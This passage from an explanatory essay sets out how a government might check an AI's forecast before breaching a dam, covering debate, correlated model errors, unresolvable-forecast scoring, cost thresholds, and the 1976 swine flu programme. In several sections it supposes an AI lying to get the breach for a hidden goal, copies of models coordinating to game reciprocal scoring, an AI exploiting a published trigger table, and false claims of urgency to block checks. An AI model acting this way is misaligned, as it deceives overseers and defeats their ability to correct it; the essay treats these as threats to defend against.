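The fourth claim doesn't hold for the dam. A research assistant that gets 1% of 1,000 minor questions wrong makes ten mistakes, and its developers can correct them and train it further. One wrong answer about the dam could cost billions, and further training wouldn't restore the dam. Buhl and colleagues limit their main argument to settings where a few mistakes do little damage, although they discuss ideas for extending it. They also say their sketch doesn't yet support a strong case for any system.

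*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this line of research for departing from how safety-critical industries work. Engineers in those industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas researchers have often presented AI safety cases as justifications after development. By that standard, the dam's engineers should ask how a debate could mislead them as part of designing it, rather than wait until they have a verdict to defend.

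### Persuasive systems and human judges

Debate relies on people recognising the better argument, but AI systems can be very persuasive whether or not they are accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

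The 56 elite debaters in the experiment, including four world champions, had chosen the issues and been paid to research them. They moved people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems moved ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as professional canvassers did.

The AI systems' advantage over human debaters seems to have come from quantity. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, the number of factual claims in a typical conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the other side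 had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of inaccurate claims.

These conversations had only one persuader, so they are more like a single AI advising the government than like a debate. An equally skilled opponent could point out the false claims. But if the judge can't tell which system is right about them, adding a second persuasive system may only bring the result closer to chance. The gain from 41% to 58% in Carro's experiment suggests that the truth keeps some advantage, at least when each turn is limited to 100 words.

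The dam's engineers could set a similar limit, allow each system only two or three factual claims per turn, and take a day to check them before the next turn. They should also wait after the debate before deciding. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Testing the judge first

The government can test how well its own engineers judge debates about dams by having them judge debates over past forecasts whose outcomes they don't know. Published accuracy rates don't measure this. Two systems could debate several hundred cases from the old inspection records that the engineers can use to backtest the forecasting system. The debaters shouldn't know the outcomes either, because knowing them would make the procedure look better than it will be for the real dam.

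Each engineer gives a probability before the debate, after every turn and at the end. If the final probabilities don't have a better average Brier score than the first ones, the debates aren't helping. The engineers should also look at the last few turns, because Irving and colleagues warn that a debate isn't working if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end.

The test has to be fairly large. A judge who gets 58 of 100 debates right could easily be guessing, because the 95% range for the true accuracy runs from about 48% to 68%. With 400 debates and the same success rate, the range would be about 53% to 63%.

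It also helps to have each system defend the true answer in some debates and the false answer in others. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes measuring how much better a system scores when it tells the truth than when it deceives. If a system wins just as often with false answers, the judge is rewarding skill in argument rather than truth.

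Past outcomes don't show whether the judge can find a particular mistake, so the government should also test the judge with planted mistakes. Someone could swap two gauge readings in a sound argument, or count the same rainfall twice, and tell one system to defend the result. In this hypothetical test, the engineers judge 100 arguments of each kind.

| Argument | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
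| Sound | 85 | 15 |
| Planted error that the opponent can find | 30 | 70 |
| Planted error that neither system can find | 80 | 20 |

Suppose an argument is either sound or contains an error that the opponent could find. The judge's acceptance would then have a likelihood ratio of 85 ÷ 30, or 2.8, and would raise an even chance that the argument is sound to 74%. If the error were instead one that neither system could find, the ratio would be 85 ÷ 80, and acceptance would raise the chance only to 52%. The government should therefore report results for the two kinds of error separately, because a judge could have a good average and still be unable to detect obfuscated arguments.

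The engineers also need to know why they missed an error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes how often a check passes a false claim even when done properly from how often the person does the check wrongly. If a second gauge in the same hole has the same fault as the first, the engineers need a different instrument. If they misread a working gauge, they need more practice or a colleague to repeat the reading.

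## Comparing forecasts from independent models

The engineers would probably feel much surer of the 60% forecast if four other AI systems also put the risk near 60%. How much surer they should be depends on why the systems agree. One possible reason is that the dam is weak, but forecasters that learned from the same books or rely on the same faulty gauge can also be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Statisticians call these correlated errors.

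### What agreement is worth

In an invented example, the engineers start with even odds that the forecast is sound. Each of the four other systems has an 80% chance of agreeing with a sound forecast and a 20% chance of agreeing with a mistaken one. If the four are independent, the chance that they all agree is 41% (0.8⁴) for a sound forecast and 0.16% (0.2⁴) for a mistaken one. Agreement from all four is therefore 256 times as likely if the forecast is sound, which raises the chance that it is sound from 50% to 99.6%.

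Suppose now that 30% of mistaken forecasts come from something all the systems share, such as a wrong belief about how old concrete breaks. In those cases, the other systems agree as readily as they would with a sound forecast. All four will then agree with a mistaken forecast about 12% of the time, the likelihood ratio drops to 3.3, and the chance that the forecast is sound rises only to 77%. The first system to agree raises that chance from 50% to 68%, the other three together add nine points, and further systems could not raise it above 77%.

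A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters that a group is worth when people average its forecasts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of forecasters and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Averaging n independent forecasts divides the variance of the error, a measure of its typical size, by n. When the errors are correlated, averaging divides the variance only by the number the formula gives. Five models with a correlation of 0.6 therefore reduce the variance only as much as 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5, independent models would. The engineers used the same correction for dams on the same river.

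| Forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Any number | No limit | At most 5 | At most 1.7 | At most 1.1 |

The formula assumes that all the forecasters are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. Real groups don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the limit in the last row matters for any plan to fix the problem by adding models. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Scott Alexander imagines hundreds of AI agents betting on each question until the error reaches "the theoretical minimum". If the agents had a correlation of 0.6, averaging hundreds of them would help less than averaging two independent ones. A market might do better than an average, because a trader profits by knowing something the price doesn't reflect,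 but a mistake that every agent makes would stay in the price.

### Programs and climate models that fail together

Software engineers once hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and the researchers ran each version on a million random inputs.

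Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed. Some students had made the same logical error, while others had made different errors that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. So having different people write the programs isn't enough to make failures independent if the problem has parts that most people get wrong.

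Climate models are also related, because research centres borrow code from one another and build new models out of old ones. *Climate Model Genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) found that models from the same centre, or with related atmospheric components, gave similar results. *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2011) estimated that 24 models were equivalent to only 7.5 to 9 independent ones. Under the formula above, an average correlation of just 0.09 would make 24 models equivalent to about eight independent ones.

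### How similar language models' mistakes are

Language models have more in common than the students did, since developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used published answers from two leaderboards to measure how often two models that both miss a multiple-choice question choose the same wrong answer.

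| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Some pairs of models almost always gave the same answer when both were wrong. For example, one Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same answer to 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

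Choosing models from different companies helped little. On Helm, sharing a company raised a pair's agreement on errors by only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect. The researchers' regression predicts that two models one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same answer to about 74% of the questions they both got wrong, up from 60%. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because good models would all be marked wrong for the same right answer.

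A third test came closer to measuring the r in the formula, which is not the same as these percentages. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well job applicants' résumés fitted various jobs, then compared those ratings with their own. The errors of a typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. With that correlation, all 20 models would be worth about 1.5 independent ones. The true correlation is probably lower, since any mistake in the human rating counts as an error by every model.

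They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have deserved their low rankings, but a good applicant whom one model ranked too low could not count on another to rank them higher. The engineers would have the same problem if they relied on 20 models to catch a danger that the first one missed.

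*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure called CAPA, which separates real similarity between models from the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and score 0. If two models with the same accuracy agree 94% of the time, they score 0.67, because 94% is two-thirds of the way from 82% to 100%. The full measure also accounts for the models' confidence in each answer.

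Using this measure, Goel and colleagues found that models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable, and that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a smaller Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a Llama model as right 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%. All nine judges still showed this preference after the researchers controlled for accuracy. So if a second model approves the dam system's explanation, that may mean only that the two models reason alike.

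Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested forecasts. If the trend has continued, today's stronger models will have more errors in common. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have all underestimated AI progress year after year, which is some reason to think that forecasts also have errors in common.

### Two AI forecasters and a question about 2040

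Alexander compared a few forecasts in Astral Codex Ten. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and he asked how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. FutureSearch's AI estimated 7% after five minutes, for $8, and cited 212 sources. Preseen's AI estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's forecast was 5 to 10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the question.

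The agreement makes a careless error less likely, because a system that had misread the question or made a random slip would probably not have landed so close to the others. But it is only weak evidence that 7% is right. Anyone who thinks that ambitious health projects seldom succeed might say 5 to 10% without reading any sources. Such AI forecasters are usually general models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with added tools and instructions, so the two may even have used the same model.

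They could also share a mistake. FutureSearch's AI called halving colds in 14 years an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". If all three forecasters underestimated how fast AI would speed up medical research, as good forecasters have underestimated AI before, all three numbers would be too low, and nobody could confirm that until 2040.

Alexander rejected the AIs' agreement on another question. He asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by monitoring data centers. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen gave it 2.2%. He decided that such systems are probably not good at this kind of question, though he admitted that it looked bad to dismiss them the first time their forecasts contradicted his view of the world. His reason is fair, because if both systems are weak on unprecedented political events, the second forecast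 does little to correct the first.

### When a larger team does worse

Adding forecasters can make a forecast less accurate. In the summer 2026 contest between AI systems and professional forecasters, Wilson found that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Every team of 30 or more did worse than the team of ten. A score of −12.08 means that the team of 274 typically gave about 11% less probability to what happened than the professionals did, such as 71% instead of 80%.

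The effective-number formula can't produce a result like this, because it assumes that the forecasters are equally good. Weak forecasters' errors can outweigh the new information they add to a team. In the spring season, the best two bots together beat the best one, teams of two to ten did about equally well, and larger teams did worse. The engineers should therefore use a handful of good systems, chosen by their scores on other questions before anyone has seen their forecasts for the dam.

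### Making the forecasts more independent

The engineers can't make the forecasters fully independent, but they can remove several of the things that would make them agree for bad reasons.

| What the forecasters might share | What the engineers can do |
|---|---|
| Training | Use models from different developers, and ask whether any of them learned from another's answers |
| Evidence | Give some models the gauge readings and others the drilling samples and inspection photographs |
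| Method | Include at least one forecast from a physical model or a count of similar dams |
| The first answer | Keep the 60% from the other forecasters, and block web searches that might find it |
| The plan | Ask only for the risk if the dam is left alone, without mentioning a breach |

Hiding the first answer matters because models often repeat a number they are given, such as a market price. Hiding the plan, as in the earlier test for honesty, also makes it harder for systems to coordinate, although two systems with a common aim might still recognise the dam and coordinate.

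If the evidence is split up, a model given only the gauge readings has less information than one given everything. The engineers could ask each model for two forecasts, the first based on part of the evidence and the second on all of it. Varied research within a single system may also help. The bot that won Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament ran several research tools in parallel, according to its developer. But this is weak evidence, because it is only one bot and people who build good bots probably do many other things better too.

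Asking one model to play several experts is a poor substitute for using several models. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that he asked researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute whether telling an AI to adopt the views of people who expect rapid AI progress would improve its forecasts. They said this doesn't work, because the AI raises all its estimates about AI without working out what those views imply. A model told to think like a pessimistic engineer might likewise raise every estimate for the dam.

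The physical model is the most valuable addition because it doesn't learn from text. Water pushes a dam downstream, and friction at the base holds it in place. Pressure under the base lifts the dam slightly and weakens that friction. An engineer can give a computer plausible ranges for the pressure, the strength of the base and the height of the next flood, have it try 10,000 combinations, and count how often the dam slides. If it slides in 1,500 of them, the estimated risk is 15%. This model may have faults, but it is unlikely to share the language models' faults unless both use readings from the same broken gauge or a wrong value from the same textbook.

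The engineers can also measure how independent their forecasters are. They could have each one predict the strength of concrete samples from other dams, wait for the laboratory results, and calculate the correlation between the errors. Predictions about whether dams collapse would be less suitable, because two forecasters that estimated every risk correctly would still have perfectly correlated errors over many dams. If both gave a dam a 60% risk of collapse and it stood, both would miss by 60 points.

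### Reading disagreement

Suppose four language models all put the risk near 60% and the physical model puts it at 15%. A simple average gives 51%. But if the language models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the four together provide about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. If the physical model is as accurate as each of them and its errors are unrelated to theirs, it should get about 41% of the weight instead of 20%, and the combined estimate falls to about 41%.

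That is a better average, but the engineers would learn more by finding out why the forecasts differ. They can put the language models' assumptions into the physical model one at a time. If the risk rises from 15% to 55% when the base is as weak as the language models assume, the forecasts differ because of the assumed strength of the base, which the engineers can check by drilling. If no assumption changes the result much, the language models are relying on something the physical model leaves out, and the engineers should require them to identify it.

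Counting similar dams can help in the same way. In the invented records, 40% of dams that were already failing collapsed when their owners left them alone, compared with 4% of healthy ones. A forecaster who says 40% and one who says 4% may disagree only about whether this dam is already failing, which an inspection could resolve.

Forecasts may disagree only because one forecaster had newer readings or counted a planned release of water as a collapse. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts and reasoning from three AI companies alongside those of experts and the public, and warns that the dates and questions covered differ between them. The engineers should give every forecaster the same wording and cut-off date. As with the consistency checks, they should also ask each model several times to avoid mistaking random variation for disagreement.

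Ratios are better than percentage-point differences for comparing small probabilities. The two AIs' answers about the treaty were only 1.2 percentage points apart, but one was more than twice the other.

If the forecasts differ widely, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that they are right, because several models may have made the same mistake. If four models agree and a fifth that used a different method does not, the engineers should be especially slow to dismiss the fifth forecast.

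### Scoring forecasts that will never resolve

If the government breaches the dam, nobody will see what would have happened if it had left the dam alone, so nobody can score forecasts of that outcome against what happened. Two methods score them against other forecasts instead.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's answers. Skilled forecasters are split into two groups that can't see each other's answers, and each person predicts the other group's median answer. The closer the prediction, the larger the reward. Someone who expects the other group to be careful and well informed should do best by working out what the evidence supports. In one experiment, people rewarded this way were about as accurate as people rewarded for predicting what actually happened. The researchers then had superforecasters use the method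 to estimate how different policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. Like judging a proposed drastic action, this involves forecasting the results of options that nobody takes.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) described the second in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. Forecasters take turns updating a public probability, and the market has some chance of closing after each turn. It then pays the last few forecasters a fixed amount and everyone else according to how much they moved the probability towards the final forecast. The market uses the final forecast in place of the true outcome because the person who made it had seen all the earlier ones. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest.

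Both methods fail if the forecasters share an error. Suppose every model in both groups estimates the risk at 60% when it is really 6%. Under reciprocal scoring, they all answer 60% and get a perfect score. If one model finds the mistake but predicts that the others will miss it, it will still score best by answering 60%. With a squared penalty like the Brier score's, it would lose 0.29 points by answering 6%.

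A lone dissenter can do better in a self-resolving market, but only by persuading later forecasters. For example, a forecaster with good evidence might move the probability from 50% to 30%. Under the logarithmic score, the dissenter gains 0.17 points if later forecasters accept the evidence and move the final probability to 20%, but loses 0.17 if they ignore it and move the final probability to 60%.

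The models can defeat these methods by coordinating their answers, even if none of them believes the wrong number. They could all answer 50% to every question, or repeat whatever percentage appears in the briefing, and get excellent scores without studying the dam. They wouldn't need to communicate, since copies of the same model are likely to think of the same strategy. The proof for self-resolving markets doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that each forecaster expects the others to be honest.

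The engineers can look for both problems by adding questions whose answers they know but the forecasters don't, such as what happened to other dams in unpublished inspection records. If the models' forecasts on these questions closely match each other but poorly match the real outcomes, their agreement about the dam deserves little weight. The test would miss models that answer honestly whenever they think the answer might be known, and coordinate only on the question about the dam, which a breach would leave unresolved.

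## Deciding whether to act, wait or take a smaller step

The government now has to use the results of these checks to decide what to do. It needs to estimate t, the probability that the forecast is sound, and to know how high t must be before each option is worth taking.

### Putting the checks together

After each new result, the engineers can update the chances that the forecast is sound, mistaken or misleading, as they did with the instrument readings. The checks affect this calculation in different ways.

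| Check | Effect on the calculation |
|---|---|
| Past record | Helps set the starting probabilities, so the engineers shouldn't count it again later |
| Consistency | A failure can lower t a lot, but a pass hardly raises it |
| Early instrument readings | Separate sound forecasts from mistaken ones, but not from misleading ones |
| Honesty tests | Separate sound forecasts from misleading ones, but not from mistaken ones |
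| Debate and other models | Add only what they reveal beyond the evidence already counted |

In the invented example, three correct readings brought t to 75%, leaving a 10% chance that the forecast is mistaken and a 15% chance that it is misleading. Suppose the system also wins a debate, with a likelihood ratio of 1.4, and four other models agree with it, with a ratio of 3.3. If the engineers multiply the odds by both ratios, the odds rise from 3 to 1 to about 14 to 1, and t rises to 93%.

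But the debaters and the four models may all have relied on the pressure gauges that produced the first three results. If those gauges are faulty, the system could win the debate and the models could agree even though the dam is healthy. The engineers have to estimate how likely each result is, given the results they have already counted. If the gauges explain nearly all of the agreement, the two new ratios are close to 1 and t stays near 75%. In practice, the engineers can group the results by the source of their evidence and estimate one ratio for each group.

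### What each option costs

To compare the options, we assume for now that the dam is safe if the forecast is unsound. Costs are in billions of dollars and are based on the full 18-month risk, although the readings would take two of those months.

The forecast has probability t of being sound. If it is sound, the government has a 60% chance of losing 30 by doing nothing, so the average cost of doing nothing is 18t. Lowering the water costs 2 and reduces that chance to 45%, so the average cost is 2 + 13.5t. Breaching costs 10 and carries a 10% chance of losing 30, so the average cost is 13. This doesn't depend on t, because the danger comes from the work itself.

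| t | Do nothing | Lower the water | Breach the dam | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.7 | 13 | Do nothing |
| 50% | 9.0 | 8.8 | 13 | Lower the water |
| 75% | 13.5 | 12.1 | 13 | Lower the water |
| 90% | 16.2 | 14.2 | 13 | Breach the dam |
| 100% | 18.0 | 15.5 | 13 | Breach the dam |

Lowering the water is cheaper than doing nothing when t is above 0.44, and breaching the dam is cheaper than lowering the water when t is above 0.81. A t of 0.75 therefore supports lowering the water. If nobody had thought of that option, the government would have compared 13.5 for doing nothing with 13 for breaching, and would have breached the dam.

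Mistakenly counting the gauges several times would also have led to a breach, because it put t at 93%. At the correct 75%, a breach would cost $0.9 billion more on average than lowering the water.

The engineers can agree on what to do without agreeing on t. An engineer who began with a 30% chance that the forecast was misleading, instead of 10%, would put t at 60% after the same readings and would still favour lowering the water. A lie detector that raised no alarm could increase t to 82%, as in the earlier example. Breaching would then be cheaper, but by less than $100 million, which is far too little to justify an irreversible step when t is such a rough estimate.

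The thresholds change little if the dam could still collapse when the forecast is unsound. If that risk is 6%, and lowering the water cuts it by a quarter, they move to 0.38 and 0.79. The cost of a collapse affects them much more. If a collapse would cost $60 billion, the thresholds would be 0.22 and 0.52, and a t of 75% would support breaching. The government should therefore check the cost estimates as carefully as the forecast, especially if the same AI supplied both.

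### When the plan hides a further harm

So far, the calculation treats a misleading forecast as an honest mistake. But a system that lies to get the dam breached may be pursuing a goal that would harm people. Suppose this hidden harm occurs only if the government breaches the dam and the forecast is misleading. The average loss from breaching then rises by the size of the hidden harm multiplied by the chance that the forecast is misleading.

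After three correct readings, the chance that the forecast is misleading makes up 60% of the remaining probability that it is unsound. If that share stays the same, the thresholds change as follows.

| Hidden harm | Average cost of breaching at t = 75% | Breaching beats lowering when t is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | $13 billion | 0.81 |
| $20 billion | $16 billion | 0.90 |
| $100 billion | $28 billion | 0.97 |

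The share would grow with more correct readings, and t could never rise above the earlier 83% limit. At that limit, lowering the water costs $13.25 billion, and a hidden harm of $1.5 billion would make breaching no better than lowering the water. If the harm could exceed $1.5 billion, no number of correct readings would justify the breach, and the engineers would need evidence that the system is honest.

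Nobody can reliably estimate a harm they haven't thought of. The government can at least look for the most likely ones by asking who would gain from an empty valley and by having people with no connection to the AI examine the plan.

### What it costs to wait

Waiting for better evidence is also risky. If the forecast is sound, the dam has a 40% chance of surviving 18 months, or nine two-month periods. If the risk is the same in each period for a dam that is still standing, its chance of surviving one period is the ninth root of 0.4, or about 90%. Waiting two months therefore carries about a 10% chance of collapse.

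If t is 75%, the overall chance of a collapse during the wait is about 7%, an average loss of $2.2 billion. Waiting is worthwhile only if the government could learn enough to make a much better choice. Suppose a test during the wait would show for certain whether the forecast is sound. There is a 68% chance that the forecast is sound and the dam survives the wait. The government would then breach the dam for $13 billion, which adds $8.8 billion to the average cost. If the forecast is not sound, the government does nothing and pays nothing. The average cost of waiting is therefore $11.0 billion, compared with $12.1 billion for lowering the water immediately.

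Real tests are less informative. Suppose the engineers drill samples from the base of the dam and have the system predict their strength. The prediction has a 90% chance of being right if the forecast is sound and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the government breaches the dam after a correct prediction and leaves it alone after a wrong one, the average cost is $11.9 billion, so waiting is still barely worthwhile. Waiting for one more instrument reading like the first three, with chances of 90% and 50%, would leave the average cost at $12.3 billion even with the best response, so it would be better to lower the water at once.

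The government may also be able to lower the water while it waits for the strength test. If most of the $2 billion is lost water and power, spread evenly over 18 months, lowering the water for two months would cost about $0.2 billion. If the forecast is sound, this would reduce the risk of collapse over those two months from about 10% to 6%. The average cost of waiting would fall to $11.7 billion, and the government could refill the reservoir if the system's prediction is wrong.

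The risk may change from month to month. If a crack is widening, the later months could be more dangerous than the first two, and waiting would be less risky than these figures suggest. If a flood season is about to start, waiting would be riskier. The engineers should ask for a separate forecast for the next two months and check that it is consistent with the 60%.

### When the system says there is no time to check

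An adviser may say a decision is urgent because it is, or to stop people from checking the forecasts. Real urgency is fairly common. For example, *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic* (2009) explains that officials have to decide on early action while an epidemic still looks modest. They must weigh the small but nearly certain harm of intervening against an uncertain chance of something much worse.

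The engineers can test a claim of urgency against the system's own forecast. At a constant hazard, a 60% risk over 18 months implies a risk of about 1.2% in the first week and 0.17% in the first day. One day's delay would cost about $50 million on average, even if the forecast were certain to be sound. That is a lot of money, but it is worth spending to check the system's consistency or ask about the dam without naming it before committing $10 billion. A claim that even a day is too long implies a much higher immediate risk, which is a new forecast that will resolve soon.

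The claim that there is no time to check is also evidence about the system. Suppose a misleading system would make this claim in 90% of cases, and a sound or mistaken one in 50%. The claim would then lower t from 75% to 67%. The engineers should also look at how often the system has called for immediate action in the past, and how often the danger arrived when predicted.

Even a real deadline may apply to only part of a plan. If the only company able to breach the dam will leave the country in a fortnight, the government has to decide by then whether to pay it to stay, but it doesn't yet have to decide whether to breach the dam.

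### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

The American government missed a distinction of this kind in 1976. The fullest account is *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), by Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, both at Harvard. Joseph Califano, the health secretary who inherited the swine flu programme, commissioned it.

In February 1976 the Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, one of whom had died. Investigators later found 13 cases and signs that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, but no spread between people anywhere else. Most people under 50 had no immunity, and experts associated a similar virus with the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans.

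On 10 March CDC's advisory committee on vaccines met to discuss the danger. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they didn't compare their numbers. David Sencer, CDC's director, then wrote a memo that called a widespread outbreak a "strong possibility". When David Mathews, the health secretary, asked for the probability, an official answered "Unknown". Mathews wrote to the budget director that day that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans in 1976. In five days a forecast of 2% to 20% had become a near certainty, though nobody had found a new case to justify the change.

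Sencer's memo also merged two decisions, whether to make the vaccine and whether to inject the whole population with it. The first was urgent because manufacturers, who grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs, had just finished making the next season's supply. Sencer and Millar explain in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that if the companies had slaughtered their roosters as usual, they could not have resumed production for several months. The government could have decided about the injections later, but the memo presented the whole programme as "go or no go", with about two weeks to choose. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, recalled "So why decide twice?" as the reasoning in the White House.

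Russell Alexander, a committee member from the University of Washington's public health school, had tried to separate the decisions. He thought doctors should be cautious about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies. According to a reporter who attended the meeting, Alexander asked how far the preparations and the disease would have to progress before the government switched from vaccinating everyone to stockpiling. Nobody answered him. Neustadt and Fineberg put his question more generally in *Reflections*, a later chapter of their book: "Which evidence would make us alter course to what?"

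Sencer's staff had a serious argument against stockpiling. A vaccine takes two weeks to give immunity, while an infected person falls ill within days. Air travellers could also carry the virus across the country before clinics were ready. Some sceptics later told Neustadt and Fineberg that their states could have planned and completed the vaccinations within two months of a new outbreak. Nobody tested that claim, and two months might have been too slow.

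President Ford announced the programme in March, and vaccinations began on 1 October. Clinics and doctors vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. The virus never appeared outside Fort Dix, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. It also reports that Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis and occasionally death, seemed about seven times as common among vaccinated people. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would be about 450 cases, though it notes that later studies gave inconsistent results. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December, and it never restarted at full scale.

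An event with a 2% to 20% chance usually doesn't happen, so the outcome doesn't show that the experts' private forecasts were bad. Sencer and Millar, who defend the programme they worked on, argue that it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake. They point out that the benefits of vaccination would have far outweighed the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome if the virus had spread. But they call the decision to begin vaccinating based on the Fort Dix outbreak "worthy of serious question and debate".

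Making the vaccine was easy to defend even at a 2% to 20% risk. Stockpiling it would have saved little money, because production accounted for $100 million of the programme's estimated $134 million cost, but it would have spared millions of people an injection against a virus that wasn't spreading. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have prepared for mass vaccination but begun it only after a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

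### Fixing the triggers in advance

A trigger is an observation, chosen in advance, that will change the plan if it occurs. Ford had announced his programme without conditions. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that this left him no grounds to reconsider in the summer, when there was no sign of a pandemic but his advisers still said one was possible.

The dam's engineers can avoid this by working out t for every likely result before they take the first reading. The table uses the same invented probabilities as before.

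| Result | t | Action agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| All three readings come true | 75% | Lower the water and test samples from the base |
| Two come true | 41% | Leave the water at its present level and keep measuring |
| One or none comes true | 8% or less | Reject the advice |
| All three come true, and the system predicts the samples' strength correctly | 93% | Consider a breach, after investigating possible hidden harms |
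| All three come true, but the system gets the samples' strength wrong | 27% | Refill the reservoir |

The government should publish this table and have the inspectorate decide which row applies. That would make it harder for the AI, or a minister who has come to favour the breach, to reinterpret a failed prediction as a partial success. If the AI reads the table, it may give whatever answers lead to the breach, so the last two rows should depend on measurements it can't influence. Those measurements would still not expose an AI that describes the concrete truthfully and lies only about whether a leaning dam will break.

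Some triggers should not depend on the system. If the crack widens by 5 mm in a week, the operators should open the gates and warn people downstream, whatever t is. A trigger also has to leave enough time to act. If the reservoir takes three weeks to drain, a sign that appears two days before a collapse can prompt an evacuation, but the government needs an earlier sign to lower the water in time.

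The government should also write down the assumptions the plan depends on. *Reflections* lists several behind the vaccination programme, including that one dose per person would be enough and that Congress wouldn't need to pass a law on liability. Both proved wrong, because children needed a different dosing schedule and manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them from lawsuits. For the dam, the government might assume that a breach would take six weeks and that farms could get water elsewhere. If either assumption proved wrong, the government would have to recalculate the costs.

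Choosing the triggers takes judgment, and the specialists on a panel may all make the same mistake. *Reflections* warns that the influenza experts knew one another well and tended towards "group think". It recommends having scientists from other fields examine the panel's logic. For the dam, a structural engineer who has never worked with the AI or the dam's staff could do this before the government publishes the table.

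### Refusing plans that people can't see the merits of

A stricter rule would not use t for the most drastic option. The government would refuse to breach the dam unless people could see for themselves why breaching it was better than the alternatives. It could still treat the AI's forecast as a warning and look for responses whose merits the engineers understand.

The case for the stricter rule is that t may be least reliable when it matters most. A highly capable system trying to bring about the breach could pass most of the checks, which would make t high for the wrong reasons. The possible hidden harm also has no known limit. The stricter rule would require the system to propose something that people can judge to be good, which greatly limits what it could gain by lying about the future.

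Researchers have tested a similar idea for training AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to repeat whatever earns it rewards, but it may earn them in ways its developers never intended, which is called reward hacking. In *MONA* (short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) address hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor now to collect undeserved rewards later.

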